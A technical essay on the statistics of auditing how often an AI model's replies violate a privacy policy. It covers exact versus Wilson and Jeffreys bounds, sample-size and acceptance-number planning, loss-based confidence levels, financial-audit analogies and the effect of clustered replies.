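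The same weakness explains the worst coverage that Brown and colleagues report for the two-sided Wilson interval. When the true rate is 0.1765/n, the coverage of a 95% interval drops to 83.8% in large samples. For a sample of 3,000 replies, that rate is about 0.006%, or 59 violations a month. About 16% of audits at this rate find a violation, and in all of those the lower end of the interval is above the true rate. The upper end causes none of the misses. Brown and colleagues offer a modified Wilson interval that reduces the lower end for the smallest counts, which removes the drop in coverage.

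### The Jeffreys interval

The Jeffreys interval comes from a Bayesian calculation. Its starting assumption about the rate is a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, a standard choice for someone with no particular information about the rate. Combining it with the data gives an upper bound very like the Beta formula for the exact bound:

u = B(1 − α; k + ½, n − k + ½)

The exact formula uses k + 1 and n − k in those places. Brown and colleagues point out that the two-sided Jeffreys interval always lies inside the exact one, so it removes some of the excess coverage.

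The Jeffreys bound is too low in a clean audit. For 0 violations in 3,000, the one-sided 95% bound is 0.064%. Under the Beta assumption, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.064%. Over repeated audits, however, the bound is unreliable. If the true rate is just above 0.064%, about 14.7% of audits are clean and give a bound below the true rate. Brown and colleagues found the same fault in the two-sided interval and fixed it by using the exact limit whenever the count is zero. With that fix, the Jeffreys and exact bounds are the same in a clean audit.

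### What the simulations found

Two recent simulation studies compare these intervals for AI evaluation, where each trial is usually a test question and the rate is the share the model answers correctly. In a simulation the true rate is known, so the researcher can count how often each interval contains it.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Coverage for the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval stayed close to the stated level at every sample size. The exact interval was wider than necessary, so they recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval instead.

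Their average says little about rare violations, since only about one in a hundred of their true rates would have been below 1%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used a fixed set of 12 rates instead, from 2% to 98%, with samples of 15 to 100 and 2,000 simulated data sets for each combination. (The paper's main subject is errors by AI judges, but this part of it assumes correct labels.) The results for two-sided 95% intervals were:

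| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.17 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.15 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.90 |
| Exact | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.03 |

Arawjo also drew small samples from the results of large real benchmarks, treating the score on the full benchmark as the true score. Average coverage was 95.8% for Wilson, 97.5% for the exact interval and 90.6% for Wald. In both tests, the exact intervals were 10% to 11% wider than Wilson's. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, uses the Wilson interval by default for yes-or-no results. The Jeffreys interval did about as well, but Arawjo wanted a non-Bayesian method for consistency with the rest of the package.

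At low rates, the behaviour of these intervals depends mainly on the expected number of violations, n × p. A 2% rate in 100 trials gives two expected violations, as does a rate of 0.067% in 3,000 replies. The simulation's results for samples of 100 or fewer are therefore relevant to rare violations in an audit of 3,000. However, all its intervals are two-sided, so its figures do not show how often the upper end alone was too low. Its lowest rate was also too high, at these sample sizes, to reach the drop in coverage to 83.8% that Brown and colleagues found, so 90.8% is Wilson's worst coverage only among the settings that Arawjo tried.

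### Average coverage or guaranteed coverage?

The case for Wilson is that, across many models and many kinds of behaviour, about 95% of its intervals will contain the true rate. Exact intervals contain it more often but are wider. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* reports that the exact two-sided interval is wider than the standard approximation by about 1/n. For a true rate of 1% and a sample of 3,000, that makes it about 5% wider, and the auditor would have to read about 9% more replies to offset the difference. Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" for anyone who does not insist on guaranteed coverage. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull, in a comment printed with their paper, also prefer Wilson for practical work.

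However, the traditional definition of a confidence interval requires coverage of at least the stated level at every possible true rate (Agresti and Min, 2001, *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*). By that definition, a one-sided Wilson bound with an actual error rate of 6.7% is not a 95% bound.

The definition matters in an audit because of how auditors plan samples. Suppose the company must show that its violation rate is at most 0.1%, and the auditor picks the smallest sample for which a clean audit gives a bound of at most 0.1%. The exact bound requires 2,995 replies and the one-sided Wilson bound 2,703, which is 292 fewer. With the smaller sample, an assistant that breaks the policy at a rate of 0.1% would pass 6.7% of the time. Planning the sample this way makes the Wilson bound's coverage lowest at the limit the audit is meant to enforce,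 and good average coverage over other rates doesn't fix that.

The complaint about waste is also weaker for one-sided bounds. Statisticians have found several two-sided intervals that keep the guarantee and are shorter than the exact interval, but these have awkward properties, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. One can produce a 90% interval that is not contained in the 95% interval from the same data, and others can split into separate pieces.

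A one-sided bound leaves no such room for improvement. Among rules that guarantee coverage and never give a smaller upper limit for a higher count, the exact bound gives the tightest possible limit for every count. Bol'shev in 1965 and Wang in 2006 independently derived this tightest rule, as Wang recounts in *On Construction of the Smallest One-Sided Confidence Interval* (2010). Suppose another such rule gives a lower figure than the exact bound for some count k, and the true rate lies between the two figures. The other rule's limit is then too low whenever the audit finds k or fewer violations. The chance of this is above α because the true rate is below the exact bound, so an auditor who wants a lower figure than the exact bound has to give up the coverage guarantee.

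### Which method for which purpose

The choice depends on what the auditor will do with the result:

- **Showing that a rate is below a limit.** Use the one-sided exact bound. Such audits usually find few violations, and the true rate could well be near the limit.
- **Describing or comparing rates.** A two-sided Wilson interval is a good default for a chart of many models, or for a monthly report that nobody will treat as a pass or a fail. Its formula fits in a spreadsheet cell, and its average coverage is close to the stated level.
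- **Showing that a rate is above a limit.** Use the exact lower limit, since the Wilson one can be seriously wrong when violations are rare.
- **Working with software that offers only Wilson intervals.** Take the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval, which is 0.128% for the company's clean audit. At low rates this figure is too low in about 2.5% of audits at most, so it is safe to report as a 95% upper bound. The shortcut of taking the upper end of a 90% interval works for exact intervals, but with Wilson it gives 0.0901% and the error of up to 6.7%.

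With more violations, the Wilson and exact bounds are nearly the same. If the auditor finds 30 violations in 3,000 replies, the one-sided 95% bound is 1.35% by either method. The Wald interval is unsuitable for audits of rare violations.

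## How are the tolerated rate, confidence level and sample size chosen?

An auditor can also use the upper-bound calculation in reverse, choosing a tolerated rate, p0, and a confidence level, 1 − α, and then finding a sample size large enough for the audit to pass. The audit passes if the exact upper bound is no higher than p0, so a system whose true rate is above p0 passes with probability at most α.

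GS and colleagues, who test control software, describe the tolerated rate as the risk that is acceptable in a deployment, and use the confidence level to limit statistical error. The auditor has to fix both before sampling. For one of their simulated robots, the upper bound on the failure rate was 3.2%, which passes at a tolerated rate of 5% but fails at 2.5%. An auditor who set the tolerated rate after seeing the bound could therefore reach either verdict.

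### The smallest sample that can pass

The simplest plan passes only clean audits. The bound for a clean audit is 1 − α^(1/n), and the auditor needs it to be no higher than p0. That is the same as requiring a system with a true rate of p0 to have a clean audit with probability α at most:

(1 − p0)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p0) ≤ ln α. Because ln(1 − p0) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

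n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p0)

For a tolerated rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, this is −2.9957/−0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the auditor needs 2,995 replies.

| Tolerated rate | Violations a month at that rate | Clean replies needed, 95% confidence | Clean replies needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The sample size is nearly proportional to 1/p0, so halving the tolerated rate from 0.1% to 0.05% doubles the sample to 5,990. Raising the confidence level has a much smaller effect, because the sample grows with the logarithm of 1/α. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence cuts the accepted error to a fifth but increases the sample by only about half.

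Kaur gives the same three sample sizes for 95% confidence. Seven of the eight sets of test prompts in that review are large enough for a tolerated rate of 1%, but none is large enough for 0.1%. A model with a true harmful-answer rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers on AdvBench's 520 prompts about 59% of the time.

### Failing a system that complies

The formula limits the risk of passing a system whose true violation rate is above the tolerated rate, but not the risk of failing a system whose true rate is below it. The second error happens often when a system passes only if the audit finds no violations.

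Suppose the company's assistant breaks the policy in 0.05% of replies, half the tolerated rate. The chance that a sample of 2,995 replies contains no violations is 0.9995²⁹⁹⁵, or about 22%. The assistant would fail about nine monthly audits a year even though its true rate was always below the limit. To pass 95% of the time, its true rate would have to be about 0.0017%, or 17 violations a month, which is 58 times lower than the limit.

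The remedy is to allow some violations and read more replies. The acceptance number, c, is the most violations an audit can find and still pass. For each c, the auditor needs the smallest sample size n that gives a system at the tolerated rate at most a 5% chance of passing. The table gives these sample sizes for a tolerated rate of 0.1%.

| Acceptance number | Replies needed | Highest observed share that passes | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% |
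|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 0.021% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 0.032% | 39% |
| 5 | 10,511 | 0.048% | 57% |
| 10 | 16,959 | 0.059% | 77% |
| 12 | 19,439 | 0.062% | 82% |

All six plans give a system at the tolerated rate a 5% chance of passing, so a higher acceptance number doesn't make a bad system more likely to pass. But it does mean checking more replies. At one minute per reply, a person would need about 50 hours for the first plan and about 324 for the last.

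The observed failure rate has to be below the tolerated rate, even in large samples. GS and colleagues calculated the sample sizes needed to show with 90% confidence that software meets a tolerated failure rate of 5%. The test needs 45 episodes if none fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail. In the last case, the observed failure rate is 4.4%.

The auditor has to choose the acceptance number in advance. An auditor who plans to allow no violations, finds one and then moves to the next row of the table gives the system a second chance to pass, which raises the error rate above 5%.

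### Choosing a sample size for a given chance of passing

Statisticians call the chance of passing a compliant system the power of the test. In *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, Krishnamoorthy and Peng tabulate the sample sizes that give 80% power at a 5% error rate. They search upwards from a small sample size because power does not rise steadily with n. In the company's audit, for example, a sample of 4,741 replies gives a bound of 0.1% or less only if it contains no violations, and an assistant with a true rate of 0.05% passes 9% of the time. With 4,742 replies, the acceptance number can be 1, and the chance of passing jumps to 31%. An auditor who read as many replies as the budget allowed could therefore have less power than one who read fewer.

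For 80% power at a true rate of 0.05%, the search ends at 19,439 replies and an acceptance number of 12. There is also an approximate formula based on the bell curve. If p1 is the true rate of the system that ought to pass, then

n ≈ [ 1.645 × √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.842 × √(p1(1 − p1)) ]² / (p0 − p1)²

Here 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error rate and 0.842 to 80% power. The formula gives a sample size of about 20,050, roughly 3% larger than necessary. Krishnamoorthy and Peng find such approximations inaccurate in some cases but useful as a starting point for the search.

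A borderline system needs a much larger sample to pass because the denominator shrinks as the true rate approaches the tolerated rate. If the assistant's true rate were 0.08% instead of 0.05%, the auditor would need about 144,000 replies for the same 80% chance of passing it. It may be cheaper to improve the assistant than to audit that many replies.

Using the Wilson method does not reduce the required sample size. Krishnamoorthy and Peng compared the exact one-sided test with the score test, on which the Wilson interval is based. The score test had more power only at sample sizes where its error rate exceeded the stated level. When they required it to stay within that level, both tests needed the same sample size.

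### The operating characteristic curve

A sampling plan consists of a sample size and an acceptance number. Its operating characteristic curve shows the probability that an audit passes at each true violation rate. Each column below gives points on one such curve.

| True violation rate | Violations a month | 0 allowed in 2,995 | 5 allowed in 10,511 | 12 allowed in 19,439 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 74% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
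| 0.02% | 200 | 55% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.03% | 300 | 41% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 22% | 57% | 82% |
| 0.07% | 700 | 12% | 26% | 40% |
| 0.10% | 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.20% | 2,000 | 0.2% | under 0.01% | practically nil |

A perfect audit's curve would stay at 100% up to the tolerated rate and then drop straight to zero. Larger samples bring the curve closer to this shape. With the largest plan in the table, an assistant passes at least 95% of the time if its violation rate is at most about 0.04%.

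The company and the auditor can use the curve to discuss a plan before anyone reads a reply. "95% confidence" describes only the row for 0.10%. The rows above it give the chance of passing the audit when the assistant complies, so they will interest the engineers who have to pass it more.

If the company expects very few violations, the smallest plan may still be reasonable. An assistant with a true violation rate of 0.001%, or ten violations a month, passes that plan's audit 97% of the time.

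### Setting the tolerated rate

A percentage is hard to judge without the volume behind it. A tolerated rate of 0.1% sounds strict, but it allows the company's assistant 1,000 violations a month. It is easier to decide first on M, the largest number of violations a month that the company could accept, and then divide by the number of replies, N:

p0 = M/N

The company might start from how many affected customers it could notify and compensate each month. If it could manage only 100, the tolerated rate is 0.01%, and an audit that finds no violations must cover 29,956 replies.

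If a company tolerates at most M violations among the N replies its system gives in a month, the tolerated rate is M/N, and the rule of three gives a sample size of n ≈ 3N/M. The auditor therefore has to read about 3/M of the replies, whatever their number. That share is 0.3% for a limit of 1,000 violations and 3% for a limit of 100. If traffic doubles from one million to two million replies a month and the limit stays at 1,000, the tolerated rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05% and the sample size doubles. A company that keeps the same tolerated rate as it grows accepts more violations each year.

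The tolerated rate must be above zero, even if a company reasonably tells its staff and engineers that no leak is acceptable. No sample short of the whole log can rule out a single violation, so the formula divides by zero when p0 = 0. The company still has to correct every leak it finds, even if the violation rate is below the tolerated rate.

### Why one rate cannot serve both minor and grave violations

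The running example's policy covers leaks of very different severity. One reply might mention what another customer ordered last week, while a different reply might print that customer's card number. Suppose each leak of the first kind costs the company $10 in apologies and vouchers, each leak of the second kind costs $10,000, and the company can bear losses of $10,000 a month from each kind.

| | Past order revealed | Card number revealed |
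|---|---|---|
| Cost of one violation | $10 | $10,000 |
| Violations a month the company can bear | 1,000 | 1 |
| Tolerated rate | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Clean replies needed at 95% confidence | 2,995 | about 3 million |

If the company applied a 0.1% limit to both card-number leaks and past-order leaks, the assistant could leak almost 1,000 card numbers a month, costing nearly $10 million, and still be within the limit. If it applied 0.0001% to both, the auditor would need about three months' output to check the rule about past orders. A compromise of 0.01% would still allow 100 card-number leaks a month, and would make the audit for past-order leaks ten times larger than necessary.

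If an audit counts serious and minor violations together, an acceptance number of 5 would pass a system that leaked five card numbers just as it would pass one that mentioned a past order five times. It is better to define a separate policy for each kind, with its own tolerated rate and acceptance number, although each additional test adds another chance of error.

Financial auditors separate cases in a similar way. *AS 2315* is the audit-sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US listed companies. It tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, and to consider the nature and cause of each deviation as well as the number. The equivalent for the assistant would be to use software to search all one million replies for card numbers, since a sample can't bound a rate that low.

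### Setting α from the costs of the two errors

Many auditors use 95% confidence out of habit. Kaur instead derives the strength of evidence needed from the losses that wrong decisions would cause. The rule compares the hypothesis that the system's violation rate is unacceptable with the hypothesis that it is acceptable. The loss ratio, L, is the loss from deploying an unacceptable system divided by the loss from needlessly delaying an acceptable one.

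The derivation takes three steps:

1. Deploying is worthwhile if the expected loss from deployment is no greater than the expected loss from delay. This holds when the odds that the system is unacceptable are at most 1/L.
2. The odds after the audit equal the odds before it, O0, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the audit's result if the system is unacceptable, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable.
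3. The likelihood ratio therefore has to be at most τ = 1/(L × O0).

The link to α is simplest when an acceptable system almost never breaks the policy. It then has a clean audit nearly every time, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is about 1. The numerator is the chance that a system at the tolerated rate has a clean audit, which the plan limits to α. The auditor can therefore set

α = 1/(L × O0)

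Suppose leaving a leaky assistant in service would cost the company $1 million, while withdrawing a sound one would cost $10,000, so L is 100. If the two hypotheses are equally likely before the audit, O0 is 1 and α is 1%. The auditor should then use 99% confidence and read 4,603 replies.

Kaur's own worked case also has a loss ratio of 100 and even odds, but it defines an acceptable system as one with half the unacceptable rate. A clean audit is then weaker evidence, because it could come from a system at either 0.1% or 0.05%. The rule requires 915 clean replies for an unacceptable rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

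The usual sample of 2,995 is far too small to justify deployment here. The chance of a clean audit of that size is 5% if the true rate is 0.1% and 22% if it is 0.05%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.22. If the two rates were equally likely before the audit, there is still about an 18% chance after it that the assistant has the unacceptable 0.1% rate. The expected loss would be about $183,000 from deploying and about $8,000 from delaying. An α of 5% means that at most 5% of bad systems pass, but bad systems can still make up much more than 5% of those that pass.

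However, a plan that required 9,204 replies with no violations would be of little practical use, because an assistant with a true rate of 0.05% would pass about 1% of the time. The auditor can allow some violations here too. Each violation is twice as likely at a true rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it doubles the likelihood ratio, and the auditor needs about 1,386 more replies to offset it. If the plan allows 20 violations, the sample grows to about 36,900 replies, and the assistant with a rate of 0.05% passes about 69% of the time.

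### The rule needs prior odds

The weak point of the rule is O0, because someone has to say how likely it is that the system is unacceptable before the audit starts. The company's record might help, for example if two of its last ten releases turned out to leak too much. For a new kind of system there may be nothing better than a guess, and it has a large effect. With a loss ratio of 100 and Kaur's definition of an acceptable system, the requirements for an unacceptable rate of 0.1% are:

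| Probability before the audit that the system is unacceptable | Prior odds (O0) | Clean replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 4,813 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 9,204 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 13,595 |

A company confident enough to put the prior odds at 1 to 100 would get a threshold of 1 and could deploy without an audit, so the company under audit shouldn't set the odds. Under Kaur's reporting template, evaluators publish the loss ratio and the prior odds alongside the threshold, so a sceptical reader can at least try other values.

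The rule also considers only two possible rates, although the true rate could be anything, and it leaves out the cost of the audit. It is probably most useful for checking whether a conventional confidence level is far from what the stakes justify. At even odds, the simple version gives an α of 50% for a loss ratio of 2 and 0.01% for a loss ratio of 10,000.

### What financial auditors do

Financial auditors face the same choices when they test a company's controls, such as a requirement that a manager approve every payment. They call an unapproved payment a deviation, and the tolerable rate is the highest deviation rate they will accept. The accepted risk is the chance of relying on a control that fails more often than that.

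In a PCAOB example with a tolerable rate of 5% and a sample of 60, the auditor may conclude that the risk is acceptably low if there are no deviations, and too high if there are two or more. The exact 95% upper bounds are 4.9% for no deviations and about 10% for two, which is consistent with both conclusions. The example doesn't cover one deviation, but the bound would be 7.7%, so the sample would fail by this method.

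*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the national offices of six large accounting firms. The five that gave figures for tests of controls mostly used 90% to 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5% to 10%, and usually planned for no deviations. These inputs lead to samples of 22 to 59 items, the same range that the formula for clean audits gives.

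A sample of 59 would be almost useless for the company's assistant, because even with no violations it could only show that the rate was below 5%, or 50,000 leaks a month. Financial auditors can accept such a high rate because a deviation often does no harm, whereas a leaked address is itself the harm the policy exists to prevent. The PCAOB points out, for example, that a payment with no sign of approval may still be proper.

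Financial auditors also combine the sample with other evidence. For tests of recorded amounts, the PCAOB's standard includes an optional model in which the auditor divides the overall accepted risk by the product of the probabilities that an error arises and that other safeguards miss it. In one example, the auditor accepts an overall risk of 5% and assumes that an error is certain to arise, that the company's controls would miss it half the time, and that other checks would miss it 30% of the time. The accepted risk for the sample is then 0.05/(1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that 30% confidence could be enough when the risks were low and other procedures were effective.

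The same reasoning could apply to the assistant. If customer complaints would reveal an unacceptable leak rate half the time, an overall risk of 5% would allow an α of 10%, and 2,302 clean replies would be enough. But this depends on an accurate estimate of how often complaints would reveal the problem, and customers may never learn that a stranger received their data. Without good evidence about the other safeguards, it is safer to keep α at 5%.

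The two errors also have different consequences in a financial audit. If a sample wrongly suggests that a control is weak, the PCAOB expects the auditor to do more testing and ordinarily reach the right conclusion, so the mistake adds work. If it wrongly suggests that a control is sound, the auditor may miss a serious error in the accounts. This helps explain why the firms can plan for zero deviations and accept the false alarms. An AI company whose product stays offline after a failed audit has more reason to pay for a larger sample.

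Public-sector auditors have a similar preference. In *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits*, Ashley, Lee and Barden describe practice at the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. They write that auditors generally accept the exact method's excess coverage because coverage below the stated level increases the risk of a wrong finding.

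### Do any standards or laws fix the numbers?

The audit standards and rules considered here leave the main choices to the auditor:

- **US financial auditing.** The PCAOB requires auditors to determine a tolerable rate but does not prescribe one. It offers 5% and 10% as examples of tolerable rates, and a risk of 5% to 10% as something an auditor "might consider". It also warns that risk levels from other fields may not suit financial audits, which draw on many related tests. That is a reason for caution about borrowing in the other direction as well. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, publishes tables of sample sizes, but the auditor has to supply the tolerable rate and the confidence level.
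- **US guidance on AI evaluation.** NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for testing language models. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.) The practices are voluntary, so they do not oblige a developer to meet any particular violation rate or sample size.
- **EU audits of large online platforms.** The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits, which can cover chatbots built into such services. Its articles on audit methods set no sample size, confidence level or tolerated violation rate.

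The EU rules require auditors to explain their choices. The auditor must choose a representative sample without interference from the platform and justify its size in the audit report. The report must also state a materiality threshold, the point beyond which deviations would affect the auditor's conclusions. The threshold can be in words or numbers, so the auditor need not state a tolerated rate as a percentage. Conclusions need a "reasonable level of assurance", which the European Commission defines as high but not absolute. One auditor could read that as 90% confidence and another as 99%, and the second would need twice as many clean replies for the same tolerated rate.

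## Are the checked outputs independent trials?

The binomial formula multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the label on one reply does not change the odds for another. Random sampling meets this condition in the company's monthly audit. The month's million replies already exist, and each one either breaks the policy or does not, so only the auditor's selection is random. Even if all the leaks happened on one afternoon, the formula would still describe the number found in 3,000 replies picked at random from the full list.

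Independence is harder to ensure when the auditor has to generate the replies. Suppose the company wants to test a new version of the assistant before release, when there is no log to sample. The auditor could collect one reply to each of 3,000 prompts drawn from past customer messages, one reply to each of 3,000 prompts on a standing test list, or ten replies to each of 300 prompts. All three designs produce 3,000 replies, but finding no violations would support a different conclusion in each.

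### Fresh prompts with one reply each

Some prompts are much riskier than others. "Where is my parcel?" will hardly ever lead to a leak, while "What did my neighbour order?" might. Write r for the chance that a reply to a given prompt breaks the policy. The binomial model assumes the same probability for every trial, so differences in r might seem to rule it out. They do not, provided the auditor draws each prompt independently from the same source:

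1. Before the draw, any prompt could come up. The chance that the trial ends in a violation is therefore the average of r over all prompts, weighted by how often each comes up. This average is the violation rate, p.
2. Every trial has this same chance, because every prompt comes from the same source.
3. The auditor draws the prompts independently and the assistant answers each one separately, so the result of one trial gives no information about another. The count is therefore binomial with probability p.

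Suppose 1% of prompts have a 10% chance of producing a violation and the rest have none, so p is 0.1%. The chance that 3,000 fresh prompts produce no violations is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, the same as if every prompt had a 0.1% chance.

The variance behaves in the same way. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's results into data variance, which arises because questions differ, and prediction variance, which arises because the model answers the same question differently each time. For yes-or-no labels, the split is

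p(1 − p) = Var(r) + E[r(1 − r)]

where E means the average over prompts. In the example, the data variance is 0.000099 and the prediction variance is 0.000900, which add up to 0.000999. Another mix of prompts with the same p would divide the total differently without changing it, so an auditor who reads one reply per fresh prompt does not need to know the division.

### A fixed list of prompts

The prompts in a fixed list such as AdvBench are not drawn at random, so the averaging step in the proof does not apply. Each prompt i has its own risk of a violation, pᵢ, and the violation count is a sum of independent trials with unequal probabilities, which follows a Poisson binomial distribution. The natural quantity to bound is p̄, the average risk over the list.

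Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, compared this count with a binomial count that has the same number of trials and the same average. He proved that the count varies most when all the probabilities are equal. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give the result with its conditions. Writing X for the count from the list and B for the binomial count:

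- P(X ≤ k) ≤ P(B ≤ k) when k is no higher than n × p̄ − 1
- P(X ≤ k) ≥ P(B ≤ k) when k is between n × p̄ and n

Counts well below or well above the average are no more likely than the binomial model implies. The variance of the count is n × p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)², so any differences between the prompts' violation probabilities reduce it.

An upper bound is too low only when the count is unusually low, so unequal risks make the exact bound safer. The condition on k causes no trouble at ordinary confidence levels. A 95% bound is too low only for counts that the binomial model would produce less than 5% of the time, and when violations are rare, any count that fails the condition is far too common for that. (The chance of such a count or a lower one is at least about 37%.)

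An audit that finds no violations needs no condition. The probability of that result is the product of the terms 1 − pᵢ, which, for a fixed average, is largest when all the terms are equal. The table shows four lists of 3,000 prompts, each with an average risk of 0.1%.

| Prompts that carry any risk | Risk of each | Chance of a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 10% | 4.2% |
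| 6 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |

The bound applies only to the average over the list. As Wang points out, running the same questions again reveals only the prediction variance, however many times the evaluator does it. The results can look very stable and still be different from what another set of equally good questions would have given. (Whether the list resembles what customers actually send is a separate matter.)

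### Several replies to each prompt

Suppose the auditor draws 300 fresh prompts and collects ten replies to each. The ten replies to a prompt form a cluster. If one of them leaks personal data, the others are more likely to do so too, because the prompt is probably a risky one.

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the labels within a cluster go together. For yes-or-no labels it has a simple meaning. Given that one reply breaks the policy, the chance that another reply to the same prompt also does is

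p + ρ(1 − p)

When violations are rare, the probability that the second reply breaks the policy, given that the first did, is almost equal to ρ. If ρ is 0, a violation in the first reply doesn't change the probability of one in the second. If ρ is 0.5, the second reply breaks the policy about half the time when the first did, and if ρ is 1, all ten replies always get the same label.

The design effect follows from adding up variances. Each of the m labels in a cluster has variance p(1 − p), and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρ × p(1 − p). The total is m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With independent labels it would be m × p(1 − p), so clustering multiplies the variance by

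design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent replies that would estimate the rate equally precisely. The table applies this to 300 prompts with ten replies each and no violations, then uses the effective sample size in the clean-audit formula.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound | Violations a month at the bound |
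|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.0998% | 998 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,579 | 0.190% | 1,896 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 545 | 0.548% | 5,477 |
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 0.994% | 9,936 |

Values as high as 0.5 are realistic, at least for some tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents on two sets of questions, GAIA and FRAMES, usually 64 times per question. GAIA requires reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES requires finding and combining facts from several documents. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES. At ten runs per question, the GAIA range would reduce 3,000 runs to an effective size of about 380 to 800. These correlations are for correct answers, but the correlation for leaks could be quite different.

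Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation between runs on the same question as desirable, because it means that an agent behaves consistently. But it also means that repeated runs give an auditor little new information. Their paper also gives a standard error that divides by the total number of runs, as if the runs were independent. With 64 runs per question and a correlation of 0.7, the true standard error for generalizing beyond the tested questions would be about 6.7 times as large.

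That formula is safe for a narrower claim about the average risk over these 300 prompts. The prompts are then fixed, and the 3,000 replies are independent trials with unequal probabilities, so Hoeffding's comparison applies and the bound of 0.0998% is valid. The replies can still be clustered for a claim about everything customers might ask.

Clusters can also arise with only one reply per prompt. Kaur notes that test-set writers often build families of prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases, and responses within a family tend to be similar. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. If that described AdvBench's 520 prompts, they would provide as much information as about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound after a run with no violations would rise from 0.57% to about 1.9%.

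### A clean audit can't show how clustered the replies are

Auditors normally estimate ρ by comparing how much labels vary between clusters and within them. When every label is "no violation", both variances are zero and the estimate is zero divided by zero. Auditors who see ten clean replies to each of 300 prompts therefore can't tell from the labels whether ρ is 0 or 1.

Standard software can hide dependence between outputs. Ashley and colleagues describe an adjustment by the statisticians Korn and Graubard, which the US Government Accountability Office uses for complicated samples. It calculates an effective sample size by dividing p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the estimated rate, by the estimated variance of p̂ and correcting for the number of clusters. With no violations, the effective size is undefined, so the method uses the actual sample size. The auditor then gets the bound for independent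 trials, even though the data in this case contain no evidence of independence.

Korn and Graubard themselves gave an example of how badly this can go wrong. A population is divided into clusters of 100 items. Every item in 10% of the clusters is a violation, and the other clusters have none. An auditor picks ten clusters at random and checks all 1,000 items. The chance of missing every bad cluster is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the method then gives an upper limit of 0.3% when the true rate is 10%. In simulations, Ashley and colleagues also found serious undercoverage in a deliberately inefficient design without clusters. They traced it to samples in which the estimated rate was exactly 0% or 100%.

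The auditor therefore has to estimate ρ from another source. If an earlier test found violations in randomly chosen replies, the auditor can resend the prompts that led to them and see how often the violations recur. A recurrence rate of about half would suggest a ρ of about 0.5. But a new version of the assistant may have different weak points, so an estimate from the old one is only a rough guide.

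### Remedies

**One reply per prompt.** This is the best remedy when prompts are plentiful. Mustahsan and colleagues show why with the variance of an average over n questions and T runs of each:

variance = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

Here σ_b² is the variance between questions and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same question. For a fixed total of nT runs, the second term stays the same, so the variance of the estimate is lowest when n is as large as possible. In their example, σ_b² is five times σ_w², and running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each. The company has plenty of past messages and pays mostly for labelling, so it has little reason to repeat prompts.

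**The prompt as the trial unit.** If the ten replies per prompt already exist, the auditor can count a prompt as a violation when any of its replies breaks the policy. The 300 prompts are independent trials, so an audit that finds no violations gives a 95% upper bound of 0.994% on the share of prompts that would produce at least one violation in ten replies. The rate per reply can't be higher than that share, so the bound applies to it too. This method doesn't need an estimate of ρ, but its bound is ten times higher than the one for 3,000 independent replies.

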